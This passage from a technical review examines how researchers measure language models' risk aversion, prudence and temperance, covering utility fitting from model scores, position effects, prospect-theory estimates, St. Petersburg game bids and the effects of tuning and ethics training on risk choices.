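Here $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the two scores and $\tau$ is the sampling temperature, which was 1 in this experiment. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model people whose choices are partly random. They assume that each option has a fixed utility plus random noise, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. They have to infer a person's utilities from many choices, but they can read the scores directly from an open-weight model, whose developers have published its parameters.

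The two formulas match exactly, but this doesn't show that a model has preferences, since any numbers fed through the sampling rule could be called utilities. They deserve the name only if the gap between them depends in a stable way on what the portfolios offer. Buchanan and Foster therefore assume a simple utility and check how well it predicts the gaps. A portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, has utility

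$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

This is the average of the quadratic function $u(x) = x - \beta x^2$, because $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ is the average squared return. A positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. The predicted gap between the scores is

$$\ell_A - \ell_B = \alpha + \kappa\,(V_A - V_B),$$

where $\kappa$ is how strongly the scores respond to utility and $\alpha$ is a bonus for the option listed first. Each pair appeared twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time. The swap reverses the utility difference but leaves the bonus with the letter A, so the two can be separated.

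Buchanan and Foster showed seven open-weight models 680 pairs in both orders. They showed five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 400 pairs in both orders, 20 times each. For the proprietary models, they estimated the same quantities from how often each letter appeared. In the main experiment, none of the models reasoned before answering.

Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio that returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10% and one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. The two are equally good if $\beta$ is 0.0057. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B is 0.0033, so without the bonus it would take the riskier portfolio about 79% of the time. Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, with an estimate of 0.0114, would take the safer one about 62% of the time.

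### Risk-averse models that react to irrelevant details

All twelve models had a positive $\beta$, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. With these values, eight of the models would usually take the riskier portfolio in the example just given, and four would usually take the safer one.

Buchanan and Foster also ran six checks on whether the answers were consistent enough to come from a stable utility.

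| Check | What a consistent chooser does | Scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the listed letters | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios equal chances | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.86 to 1.00 |
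| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

The perfect monotonicity scores partly reflect risk aversion, because a risk lover could reasonably prefer the portfolio with the lower return and higher risk. The low scores for reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives also need careful interpretation, because both indices fall as the gaps between scores grow. A model that responds weakly to everything therefore does well on them. Llama 3.1 8B has the best results on both and by far the smallest $\kappa$. When Buchanan and Foster trained versions of that model to respond more strongly to utility, its score for irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.95 to 0.50.

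Even so, the effect of position is large enough to change choices. Qwen 3 14B's average bonus for the first option is 1.38, and the utility difference in the example moves its scores by 1.33 toward the riskier portfolio. The model therefore picks that portfolio about 94% of the time when it comes first, but only about half the time when it comes second, because the two effects then nearly cancel.

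The order of the options matters most when they are close in value. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, the open-weight models never picked the same letter after the two portfolios were swapped. They did so for 14% of ordinary trade-offs between risk and return, and for 42% of pairs with equal utility on the fitted curve. Under quadratic utility, the two options in a prudence or temperance pair also have exactly equal utility.

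The estimates of risk aversion also depend on the prompt. When the portfolios appeared in a compact table instead of in full sentences, $\beta$ for Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost risk neutral. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, while Gemma 4 31B's hardly changed.

Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased their bias towards one position in every case, while risk aversion rose in two and fell in two. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first position was worth roughly 5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 16 with it.

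### Why this curve cannot show prudence or temperance

The third and fourth derivatives of $x - \beta x^2$ are zero for every value of $\beta$, so the estimates can differ between models only in risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster set out to measure only risk aversion, and they describe the quadratic as an approximation.

A richer formula would not have been enough, because the menus also give too little information about each lottery. The two lotteries in a prudence or temperance pair have the same mean and standard deviation, so their descriptions in menus of this style would be identical. The choice between them would show only which option letter the model tends to pick.

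A researcher can look for prudence in such menus indirectly by assuming that the model takes the returns to follow a normal distribution. A prudent model should then penalise a given standard deviation less when the expected return is higher. The quadratic formula doesn't allow for this, since its penalty for a given $\sigma$ is the same at every $\mu$. A researcher could add a term that lets the penalty vary with $\mu$ and see whether it improves the fit. But the prompt doesn't mention a normal distribution, and a model that associated high-return investments with crashes might give the same answers for a different reason.

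The quadratic accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' score gaps on the 680 pairs, which Buchanan and Foster selected to make the estimates precise. On randomly drawn pairs it accounts for only 48% to 71%, although the estimates of $\beta$ barely change. Some of this drop is expected, because the selected pairs have larger differences, which any reasonable formula would predict more easily. The rest could come from higher-order attitudes, position effects that vary between menus, or habits unrelated to utility.

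Quadratic utility also has a well-known flaw, which is that it peaks at a return of $1/(2\beta)$ and falls beyond it. For Ministral the peak is at 44%, so the fitted curve gives a return of 60% less utility than one of 44%. If annual returns are normally distributed with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, they would exceed the peak about one year in eight.

In a final experiment, Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the quadratic with a chosen $\beta$. For a target of 0.0045, the estimate on new menus was 0.00456. This is good evidence that the method recovers a quadratic preference when a model has one, but not that models without this training have one. A developer who used this method to instil a client's risk attitude would be aiming at a utility function with no prudence or temperance.

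### The prospect-theory fits of 2024

Earlier researchers used curves with the opposite flaw, which imply that almost any risk-averse model is prudent and temperate. They took their formulas from prospect theory, which uses a reference point and distorted probabilities.

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, gave nine models 56 gambles, 100 times each. For every gamble, the model accepted or rejected seven sure amounts, and the point where it switched gave its certainty equivalent. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched consistently enough for the researchers to analyse. Both were less risk averse over gains than people are. Over losses, GPT-4 Turbo was risk seeking, like people, but GPT-4 was risk averse. The sample prompt states the gamble's expected value, which may have encouraged the models to compare averages.

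In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro 300 times each with lists of lotteries. In every row of one list, option A paid 20 with a 30% chance and 5 otherwise. Option B paid 2 with a 90% chance and otherwise a prize that rose from 34 in the first row to 850 in the fourteenth. The model named the last row in which it would still choose A. An expected-value maximiser switches to B in the eighth row, where the prize first exceeds 77. The instructions required every model to switch to B at some row.

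Both studies describe the value of a gain $x$ with a power function, $v(x) = x^a$. If $a$ is between 0 and 1, this function has constant relative risk aversion, with $\gamma = 1-a$, and its derivatives alternate in sign. Without probability weighting, any chooser whose exponent is in this range therefore counts as prudent and temperate over gains.

The formula fixes the strength of the attitudes as well. Multiplying the ratios $-v''/v'$, $-v'''/v''$ and $-v''''/v'''$ by $x$ gives relative measures of risk aversion, prudence and temperance, which for a power function are simply $1-a$, $2-a$ and $3-a$. The averages that Jia and colleagues report, including a human sample from earlier research, imply these values:

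| Chooser | Exponent $a$ | Risk aversion | Prudence | Temperance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| People | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 2.48 |

The last two columns are the risk-aversion column plus 1 and plus 2, respectively, so Gemini's close match to people on temperance, for example, just repeats its match on risk aversion.

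In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a constant relative risk aversion utility function to the choices of two language models and of human participants. They found both models more risk averse than the people, but this result does not show whether the models were also more prudent.

A fitted curve can imply prudence even when it describes the choices badly. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted prospect theory to seven models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and checked whether it predicted their choices. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B failed both tests of fit, but their exponents were 0.59 and 0.50, within the seven models' range of 0.43 to 0.60. A reader going by the exponents alone would class all seven models as prudent and temperate.

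### Losses and distorted probabilities

For a loss, prospect theory uses $v(x) = -\lambda(-x)^b$, where $x$ is negative and $\lambda$ is greater than 1 if losses weigh more than gains. The derivatives are then

$$v'' = \lambda b(1-b)(-x)^{b-2},$$
$$v''' = \lambda b(1-b)(2-b)(-x)^{b-3},$$
$$v'''' = \lambda b(1-b)(2-b)(3-b)(-x)^{b-4}.$$

If the exponent $b$ is between 0 and 1, the second, third and fourth derivatives of utility are all positive, so the chooser is risk seeking, prudent and intemperate over losses, like the people who combine good with good. If $b$ is between 1 and 2, all three derivatives are negative, and the chooser is risk averse, imprudent and temperate. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 was risk averse over losses, which implies an exponent above 1. If the exponent was also below 2, the formula implies that GPT-4 was imprudent over losses, although nobody had offered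 it a choice that could reveal this.

When a gamble can produce both gains and losses, the reference point can matter more than the curve. In the temperance pair, the temperate lottery pays 130 or 70, and the intemperate one pays 160 or 40 with probability 1/8 each and 100 otherwise. Suppose a model starts with 100 and treats that as its reference point. Ignoring probability weighting, and using the same exponent for gains and losses as Jia and colleagues do, the two lotteries are worth

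$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,30^a(1-\lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{8}\,60^a(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda$ above 1, both lotteries have negative value, but the intemperate one is less negative because it usually leaves the chooser with no gain or loss. All three models in that study had an average $\lambda$ above 1, so their fitted values predict the intemperate choice. If the models instead treat the final amounts as gains, the same values predict the temperate choice. Both predictions hold when the estimated probability weighting is included. The fitted parameters therefore don't show whether these models are temperate without an assumption about the reference point.

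Probability weighting can also produce higher-order attitudes when the value curve is straight. Jia and colleagues use the weighting function $w(p) = \exp[-(-\ln p)^{s}]$, which exaggerates small probabilities when $s$ is below 1, and give an average $s$ of 0.69 for people. Suppose someone has that weighting and a straight value curve, and the weights depend on the ranking of the outcomes, as in cumulative prospect theory. This person values the prudent lottery at 81.7 and the imprudent one at 73.9, but the temperate lottery at 97.6 and the intemperate one at 98.2, so they would look prudent and intemperate.

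A slightly curved utility function may not reverse this. With an exponent of 0.88, the intemperate lottery is still slightly better (97.2 against 97.0), even though the fourth derivative has the sign that temperance requires.

### What would identify the higher orders

One solution is to fit a curve whose derivatives can be positive or negative. Schneider and Sutter did this with their pupils, using certainty equivalents for coin flips between many amounts. The approach should suit language models, which can answer thousands of questions where a pupil answers 18. More answers would reduce random error in the fourth derivative but would not remove bias caused by the prompt's wording.

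Buchanan and Foster's regression could also be extended. Adding two terms to the quadratic gives

$$u(x) = x - \beta x^2 + c_3x^3 - c_4x^4,$$

which allows prudence and temperance to vary separately from risk aversion. The menus would have to list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, and their third and fourth moments would have to vary independently of the mean and variance. Otherwise the regression could not tell the new terms from the old ones.

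The alternative is to hold the mean and variance equal within each pair, as the standard human experiments do. For the four-term utility above, the difference in average utility is exactly $9{,}000\,u'''(80)$ between the prudent and imprudent lotteries, and $-101{,}250\,u''''$ between the temperate and intemperate lotteries. Neither expression depends on risk aversion, so an error in estimating $\beta$ cannot be mistaken for prudence or temperance.

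These differences may be small compared with the effect of position. Suppose Qwen 3 14B had the log-utility chooser's preferences, worth 3.6 units of money in the prudence pair and 0.8 in the temperance pair, and responded to one unit of money as strongly as it does to one percentage point of expected return. Its scores would then shift by about 2.3 toward the prudent lottery and about 0.5 toward the temperate one, compared with 1.38 toward whichever lottery is listed first. It would usually pick the prudent lottery in either position, but in the temperance pair it would usually pick whichever lottery came first. An experimenter would need to show each pair in both orders and measure the size of the preference, because just counting the letters chosen could miss the model's temperance.

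## Language models compared with people on the same gambles

Researchers can compare language models with people directly, without a utility function, by giving both the same gambles and checking whether they choose alike. One 2026 study did this with 20 models and 360 people. Another gave 28 models a famous gambling puzzle and compared their answers with earlier experimental findings about people. Neither study included a pair of gambles that tests for prudence or temperance.

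### An experiment with 20 models and 360 people

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, used three pairs of options:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The amounts differ slightly from those in classic experiments so that a model is less likely to recall published results. An expected-value maximiser picks A in the first two pairs and B in the third.

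The researchers varied four features of the question:

- **Order.** Either option could come first.
- **Gains or losses.** In half the questions, each prize became a loss of the same size.
- **Explanation.** The prompt asked for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence explanation, or a choice with a brief mathematical one.
- **Odds or history.** The prompt either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, drawn at random. The "DH gap" of the title is the difference between choices from descriptions and choices from histories.

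Each model answered 324 different questions, ten times each. The human participants, recruited online in the United States, answered six questions each.

Ge and colleagues calculated the share of times each model chose a given option in every version of a question. They then correlated these shares between each pair of models, and between each model and both the human participants and an expected-value maximiser. A correlation of 1 means that two choosers' shares rise and fall together across all the versions.

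### Reasoning models and conversational models

The seven commercial models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value maximiser. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers call conversational models, all had correlations below 0.5. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and mostly about 0.6 or less across groups. The split persisted when the researchers changed the prompt's opening words.

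Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models chose much like people, and the reasoning models were generally further away. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of an expected-value maximiser, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value.

The order of the options had almost no effect on the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. People were more like the reasoning models in this respect. The same was true of the switch between gains and losses, but that result is harder to interpret because turning a prize into a loss creates a different gamble, while a framing experiment would reword the same one. In pair 2, for instance, an expected-value maximiser takes the 80% chance of winning 5,000 but prefers a sure loss of 3,500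 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000.

Reversing the choice in this way gets the maximum score on Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency. Someone who takes the certain option both times, as a risk-averse person might, scores zero. The conversational models' low scores could therefore reflect a steady preference for certainty as well as sensitivity to framing. A group that splits evenly in both versions also gets the maximum score, so the human score doesn't show that individual people were consistent.

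In a test of higher-order attitudes, prudence and temperance would score differently on the same measure, because turning gains into losses reverses a lottery's skewness but leaves its kurtosis unchanged. Someone who was prudent over both gains and losses would score 1, while someone who was temperate over both would score 0.

When people saw histories of past payoffs instead of stated odds, their choices moved closer to expected value. The same change moved the choices of all seven commercial models away from expected value and made them more human-like. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models. Many of the models came closer to expected value with 100 past payoffs than with 20, so the length of the list is unlikely to have caused the shift.

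Payoff histories would be a poor way to present a temperance pair. Two rare outcomes, 160 and 40, distinguish the intemperate lottery in the worked example, and a random history of 20 payoffs would miss at least one of them about 14% of the time.

Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical one often reversed part of that shift. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may just become wordier when asked for mathematics. They did not control whether a model explained itself before or after choosing, and an explanation that comes after the choice cannot have influenced it.

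### Evidence that reasoning training drives the split

Developers of open-weight models often release a conversational and a reasoning version of the same model. Ge and colleagues compared three such pairs, using a fitted number that they call decisiveness. A value near zero means that a model chooses almost at random, and 1,000, the highest value allowed, means that even a small difference in utility nearly always settles the choice. These are the results when the prompt stated the odds:

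| Model | Decisiveness over gains | Decisiveness over losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B, conversational | 215 | 121 |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In each pair, the version trained for mathematics or reasoning was far more decisive and followed expected value more closely. The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the split.

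The Allen Institute for AI published versions of its Olmo models from intermediate stages of training, so the stages can be compared. The reasoning version was already highly decisive (1,000 over gains and 509 over losses) after the first stage, in which it learned from example answers. Two later stages, one using preferences between answers and one using reinforcement learning, made no systematic difference.

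The conversational Olmo model started from that same first-stage reasoning model, and its decisiveness fell to 309 and 130 after further training on example answers. So a model can later lose some of the effect of reasoning training, and its most recent training examples may matter more than whether it was ever trained on mathematics.

These comparisons leave two explanations open. Reasoning versions usually work through a problem at length before they answer, so the extra working could matter as much as any lasting change from training. Their training examples also differ from those used for the conversational versions in more than mathematics.

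An inability to calculate expected value probably isn't holding the other models back. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that most older models also calculated it, usually correctly, even when they chose against it. Newer models are more likely to act on the result.

### What the three pairs leave open

Reasoning models may be less neutral about risk than their agreement with expected value suggests. Take a chooser with the utility function $u(x) = x^a$. In pair 2, this chooser prefers option A when

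$$0.8 \times 5000^a > 3500^a,$$

which holds for any exponent above 0.63. Pair 1 requires an exponent above 0.73 for option A, and pair 3 requires one below 1.24 for option B. Anyone with an exponent between 0.73 and 1.24 therefore makes the same three choices as an expected-value maximiser. With an exponent of 0.75, that person would also be risk averse, prudent and temperate.

Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect-theory curves to the choices, but the results are too unstable to narrow this down. For GPT-5.1, their main estimate of the exponent is 0.87, which falls outside the 95% confidence interval given in the appendix (1.28 to 1.35), and a second version of the formula gives 1.33. A value curve with an exponent of 0.87 implies risk aversion, prudence and temperance over gains, while an exponent of 1.33 reverses all three. For the human participants, the two versions of the formula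 give 0.87 and 0.04 while fitting the choices about equally well. The researchers advise caution about the exact values.

More data on the same pairs would not reveal prudence or temperance, because under expected utility each choice depends on utility at only three amounts, such as 0, 3,500 and 5,000 in pair 2. Three points can show whether a curve bends, but detecting the sign of its third derivative (prudence) takes at least four points, and the fourth (temperance) takes at least five.

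The reasoning models' stability may not carry over to prudence and temperance pairs either. In each of the three pairs above, one option has a higher average, so a model that calculates averages can use them to choose the same option in either order. The options in a prudence or temperance pair have equal averages, so their order could matter again.

### The St. Petersburg game

A model may give the same answer as people for different reasons, in which case the agreement could disappear when the question changes. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases with the St. Petersburg game, which Bernoulli developed his theory of expected utility to explain.

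In this game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is \$2 if heads comes on the first flip, \$4 if it comes on the second, \$8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The average payoff is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots,$$

which is infinite. An expected-value maximiser would pay any price to play, but people typically offer only a few dollars.

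Huang and colleagues asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, to state the most they would pay. Nearly all the models answered without reasoning first. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, 26 gave a finite bid, with a median of \$10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, with a median of \$20. The study doesn't list the bids by model.

On the surface, most of the models answered as people do. Even when the prompt told them to calculate the average payoff first, which is infinite, 23 of the 28 gave a finite bid, so a failure to calculate the average doesn't fully explain their answers. But the prompt may have influenced the amounts, because it asked for a number "e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.", and the two medians match the first two examples.

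### Whether the bids change as people's do

Huang and colleagues then changed the game in four ways to see whether the models' bids would shift in the directions that earlier research on people suggests. They call this a test of mechanisms, but it examines patterns in the answers and cannot show how a model arrives at them.

- **Shorter game.** The game ends after 20 flips, with a prize of about \$1 million if heads has not appeared. The average payoff is now exactly \$21. A human-like bid is lower than the original one.
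- **Repeated play.** The player has \$10,000 and plays 100 times at the same price, so they can afford at most \$100 per play. A human-like bid is below \$100 but above the bid for a single play by someone with \$100.
- **Wealth.** The player has either \$100 or \$10,000. A human-like bid is higher for the richer player but well short of everything they have.
- **Occupation.** The player sorts farm produce, works as a nurse or manages computer systems. Human-like bids rise with the typical salary.

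Bids that followed these patterns counted as human-like. Bids at a mathematical limit, such as \$21 in the shorter game or \$100 per play, counted as "computationally rational", as did infinite ones. The rest were in between. At a sampling temperature of zero, the 28 models divided as follows:

| Change | Human-like | In between | At a mathematical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter game | 1 | 2 | 25 |
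| Repeated play | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Wealth | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Occupation | 4 | 24 | 0 |

The shorter game gives the clearest evidence that many bids do not come from a stable attitude to risk. It pays the same as the original if heads appears within 20 flips and less if it doesn't, so nobody who prefers more money to less should offer more for it. At the higher temperature, about half the models bid \$10 or less for the original game, but all but two bid at the mathematical limit for the shorter one, so at least eleven models must have offered more for the shorter game.

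A likely explanation is that the models used two different procedures. The original game has no finite average, so they may have bid the kind of figure that people usually give. When the average was \$21, they bid the average. Most of these models tracked expected value closely without reasoning first, which also complicates the split that Ge and colleagues found.

The models' bids are just as far from human caution in the tests of wealth and repeated play. Under log utility, a player with \$100 should bid at most about \$7.80, and one with \$10,000 about \$14.20. Thirteen models instead bid nearly everything they had, or an infinite amount. In repeated play, fifteen models bid \$100 per play, which would use up the entire \$10,000. Bidding this much would lose money more than 97% of the time.

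The small numbers in the human-like column partly reflect strict criteria, which Huang and colleagues based on earlier research, without recruiting participants. Even a perfectly consistent chooser with log utility could fail them. For someone with \$100, cutting the game to 20 flips lowers its value by about a hundredth of a cent, so the bid in whole dollars would stay the same, and an unchanged bid does not count as human-like. If the three workers had wealth equal to a year's salary, their bids would be about \$16, \$18 and \$19, and a model that rounded all three to \$20 would also fail. But strict criteria cannot explain why so many models bid the exact average or all their wealth.

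Telling the models to imagine being human helped only a little. Across all four changes, the number of human-like results rose from 13 to 27 out of 112. In the shorter game, only one model moved in a human-like direction.

Three Qwen models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions. At a temperature of zero, tuning lowered the bid in 25 of 48 comparisons but raised the number of human-like patterns only from 2 to 5 out of 42. At the higher temperature, tuning reduced that number from 3 to 1. Tuning thus often made the models bid more cautiously, but it did not reliably make their bids follow human patterns.

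### What a low bid can reveal about prudence

The prizes in the St. Petersburg game are extremely right-skewed, with many small ones and a tiny chance of an enormous one. Risk aversion lowers what a person will bid to play, and so does doubt that anyone could pay the largest prizes. A liking for right skew raises it, so a single bid combines all three influences.

For example, a chooser with log utility and \$1,000 would pay at most \$10.95 to play the original game. An expected-value maximiser who believed that the prize could never exceed \$1,024 would pay at most \$11. Both might offer \$11 if they rounded to the nearest dollar, although the first is prudent and temperate and the second is risk-neutral. A third person might ignore utility and look only at what the game usually pays, which is \$2 or \$4 three times out of four. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Hayden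 and Michael Platt that favours this kind of explanation for people's low bids.

Changing the player's wealth comes closest to a test of prudence. People whose absolute risk aversion falls as they get richer will pay more for the same gamble, and decreasing absolute risk aversion implies prudence. The five models whose bids rose moderately with wealth are consistent with decreasing absolute risk aversion, but so is a model that always bids a tenth of the wealth stated in the prompt.

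A model whose bids did not change with wealth could still be prudent, because constant absolute risk aversion implies both prudence and constant bids. In this study, constant bids would not count as human-like.

To test whether a model shares people's mechanism for temperance, a researcher would also need to do more than show that its average matches theirs. The researcher could, for instance, shrink one of the two gambles and check whether the model makes temperate choices less often, as people in the Dutch panel did.

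## How each stage of training changes risk choices

A base model should already show human-like attitudes to risk if models learn them from pretraining text. If instruction tuning or human feedback produces these attitudes, they should appear, or at least become more consistent, in later versions of the same model. Researchers have compared versions in this way for risk aversion, but apparently not for prudence or temperance.

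### Base models and their tuned versions

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared six open-weight models of similar size: two base models, their instruction-tuned versions, a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, and a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

On a 13-question survey used in financial planning, all six models scored in the "average" category for risk tolerance. This is weak evidence of a moderate attitude to risk, because random answers would also score near the middle of the scale.

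The models then chose between thousands of pairs of lotteries. Each lottery had two possible payoffs, an average between \$100 and \$1,000, and a 20% to 80% chance of the larger payoff. Wang and colleagues fitted several families of utility function to the choices and checked how often each one predicted choices that they had held back. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the best results for pairs with different averages:

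| Model | Best-fitting family | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Epstein–Zin | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | Epstein–Zin | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | Constant relative risk aversion | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | Constant relative risk aversion | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | Epstein–Zin | 74% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | Expo-power | 60% |

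The results suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's choices more regular, but only the Llama comparison is reliable. Qwen's base and tuned versions have identical accuracies, to two decimal places, for six of the seven families in the full results. Two different models are unlikely to match that closely by chance, so this may be a reporting error.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that models tuned on human feedback fit badly, but their experiment doesn't isolate feedback. The tuned Qwen model, which they describe as trained to align with human preferences, fits fairly well. The worst-fitting model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and a limit of 50 tokens (word fragments) per answer left it little room to reason.

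Tuning also made the models better at adopting an attitude on request. When prompted to act as a cautious or an aggressive investor, the base Llama had survey scores ranging from 21 to 31, while the tuned version's ranged from 15 to 42. A base model may have learned many human attitudes, and tuning may determine which one it shows by default and how firmly.

### When a fitted curve has no meaning

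All six best-fitting curves imply prudence and temperance, including the one that predicts only 60% of its model's choices. Once again, the signs come from the formulas. The Epstein–Zin function, for example, was designed for decisions over time, but for a lottery that pays out at once it reduces to

$$U = \left[(1-\delta)c^{\rho} + \delta\,C^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad C = \left(E\,x^{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

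Here $c$ is a small constant, $\delta$ and $\rho$ describe preferences over time, and $C$ is the certainty equivalent under constant relative risk aversion. Since $U$ always rises with $C$, the Epstein–Zin function ranks lotteries exactly as constant relative risk aversion does. Yet the Epstein–Zin curves predicted 94% of the tuned Llama's choices, while those labelled constant relative risk aversion predicted only 56%, so the difference must come from the estimation.

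The Epstein–Zin curve correctly predicted only 31% of the choices made by the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, which also suggests a problem with the estimation. Reversing those predictions would have made 69% of them correct, more than the best-fitting curve got right. The model may have followed a fairly steady rule that none of the fitted curves captured.

The sign of $u'''$ indicates whether a model is prudent only if the utility function predicts the model's choices. If no utility function fits, Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's definition still applies, provided that the model's preference between lotteries is consistent. Asking each question many times, with the lotteries in both orders, would show whether a model whose choices fit no utility function answers at random or follows some other consistent rule.

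### Training on ethics makes models more cautious

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models on five tasks, 100 times each:

- say whether it is risk averse, risk neutral or risk loving;
- rate its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10;
- decide how much of \$10 to bet, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake;
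- pick one of six lotteries, ranging from a sure 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70;
- divide money between a stock-market fund and Treasury bonds, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The models differed widely. Models ranked safer on a commercial leaderboard tended to be more risk averse, but the relationship was weak. In the rating and fund tasks, the ranking accounted for only about 9% of the variation.

To test for a causal effect, Ouyang and colleagues trained five models on 178 example conversations that demonstrated harmless, helpful and honest answers. The effect was clearest in Mistral 7B, which started with the fewest ethical constraints. Its accuracy on the ethics questions rose from about half to nearly 100%, and it became more cautious in every task:

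| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Amount bet out of \$10 | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Lottery chosen (1 is safest, 6 is riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 |
| Share in the stock fund (0 to 10) | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Across the five models, a 10% rise in the ethics score reduced risk taking by 2% to 8%. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an earlier version of the work, covered 30 models and found a shift in the same direction.

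The caution doesn't seem to come from the word "risk" in the training examples. The word appears in some of the harmlessness examples but in none of the helpfulness or honesty examples, yet training on any of the three sets made Mistral describe itself as risk averse every time. The size of the effect is less certain because the estimate relies on only five changes in ethics scores, one per model, and Mistral's score nearly doubled while GPT-4o's had little room to rise.

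It is also unclear whether the trained Mistral model has a stronger risk preference or has just become less responsive to instructions. When told to be risk loving, risk neutral or risk averse, the original model bet \$8.16, \$7.16 and \$1.78. After training on all three sets, it bet nothing in all three cases. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as persistent risk aversion, but a model that ignored the instruction would give the same answers. The version trained only on harmlessness still followed the instruction, betting \$9.00, \$4.39 and \$0.10. Full training also cut Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so it changed more than ethics and risk taking.

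The fully trained Mistral bet nothing when it had \$100 to bet from. If the winner keeps the stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average. For anyone with a smooth utility curve, the harm from risk shrinks faster than the average gain as the bet gets smaller, so betting a few cents is always better than betting nothing. Ordinary risk aversion, however strong, therefore can't explain the zero bet, but loss aversion or a simple rule against gambling could.

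This experiment doesn't test human feedback either. Ouyang and colleagues trained the models to copy written answers and did not use raters' comparisons.

### Why more caution need not mean more prudence

None of these tasks can show whether the extra caution came with more prudence or temperance. In the lottery task, for example, every risky option is a coin flip between two amounts, so the options all have zero skewness and the same kurtosis, and differ only in average and spread.

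Risk aversion can change without any change in prudence or temperance. Quadratic utility is an example, because its third and fourth derivatives are always zero. With $u(x) = x - bx^2$, raising $b$ from 0.001 to 0.003 makes the curve bend three times as sharply and raises the risk premium for a coin flip between 130 and 70 from 1.1 to 6.4, which is more than the 4.6 that a chooser with log utility would pay. At both values of $b$, the chooser is indifferent in the prudence pair and in the temperance pair.

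Greater risk aversion can even come with less prudence. With $u(x) = x - cx^3$, raising $c$ makes the second derivative more negative, which makes the chooser more risk averse, and the third derivative more negative, which makes the chooser more imprudent.

Risk aversion and temperance do tend to go together in people, but training a model to be more cautious need not reproduce that correlation.

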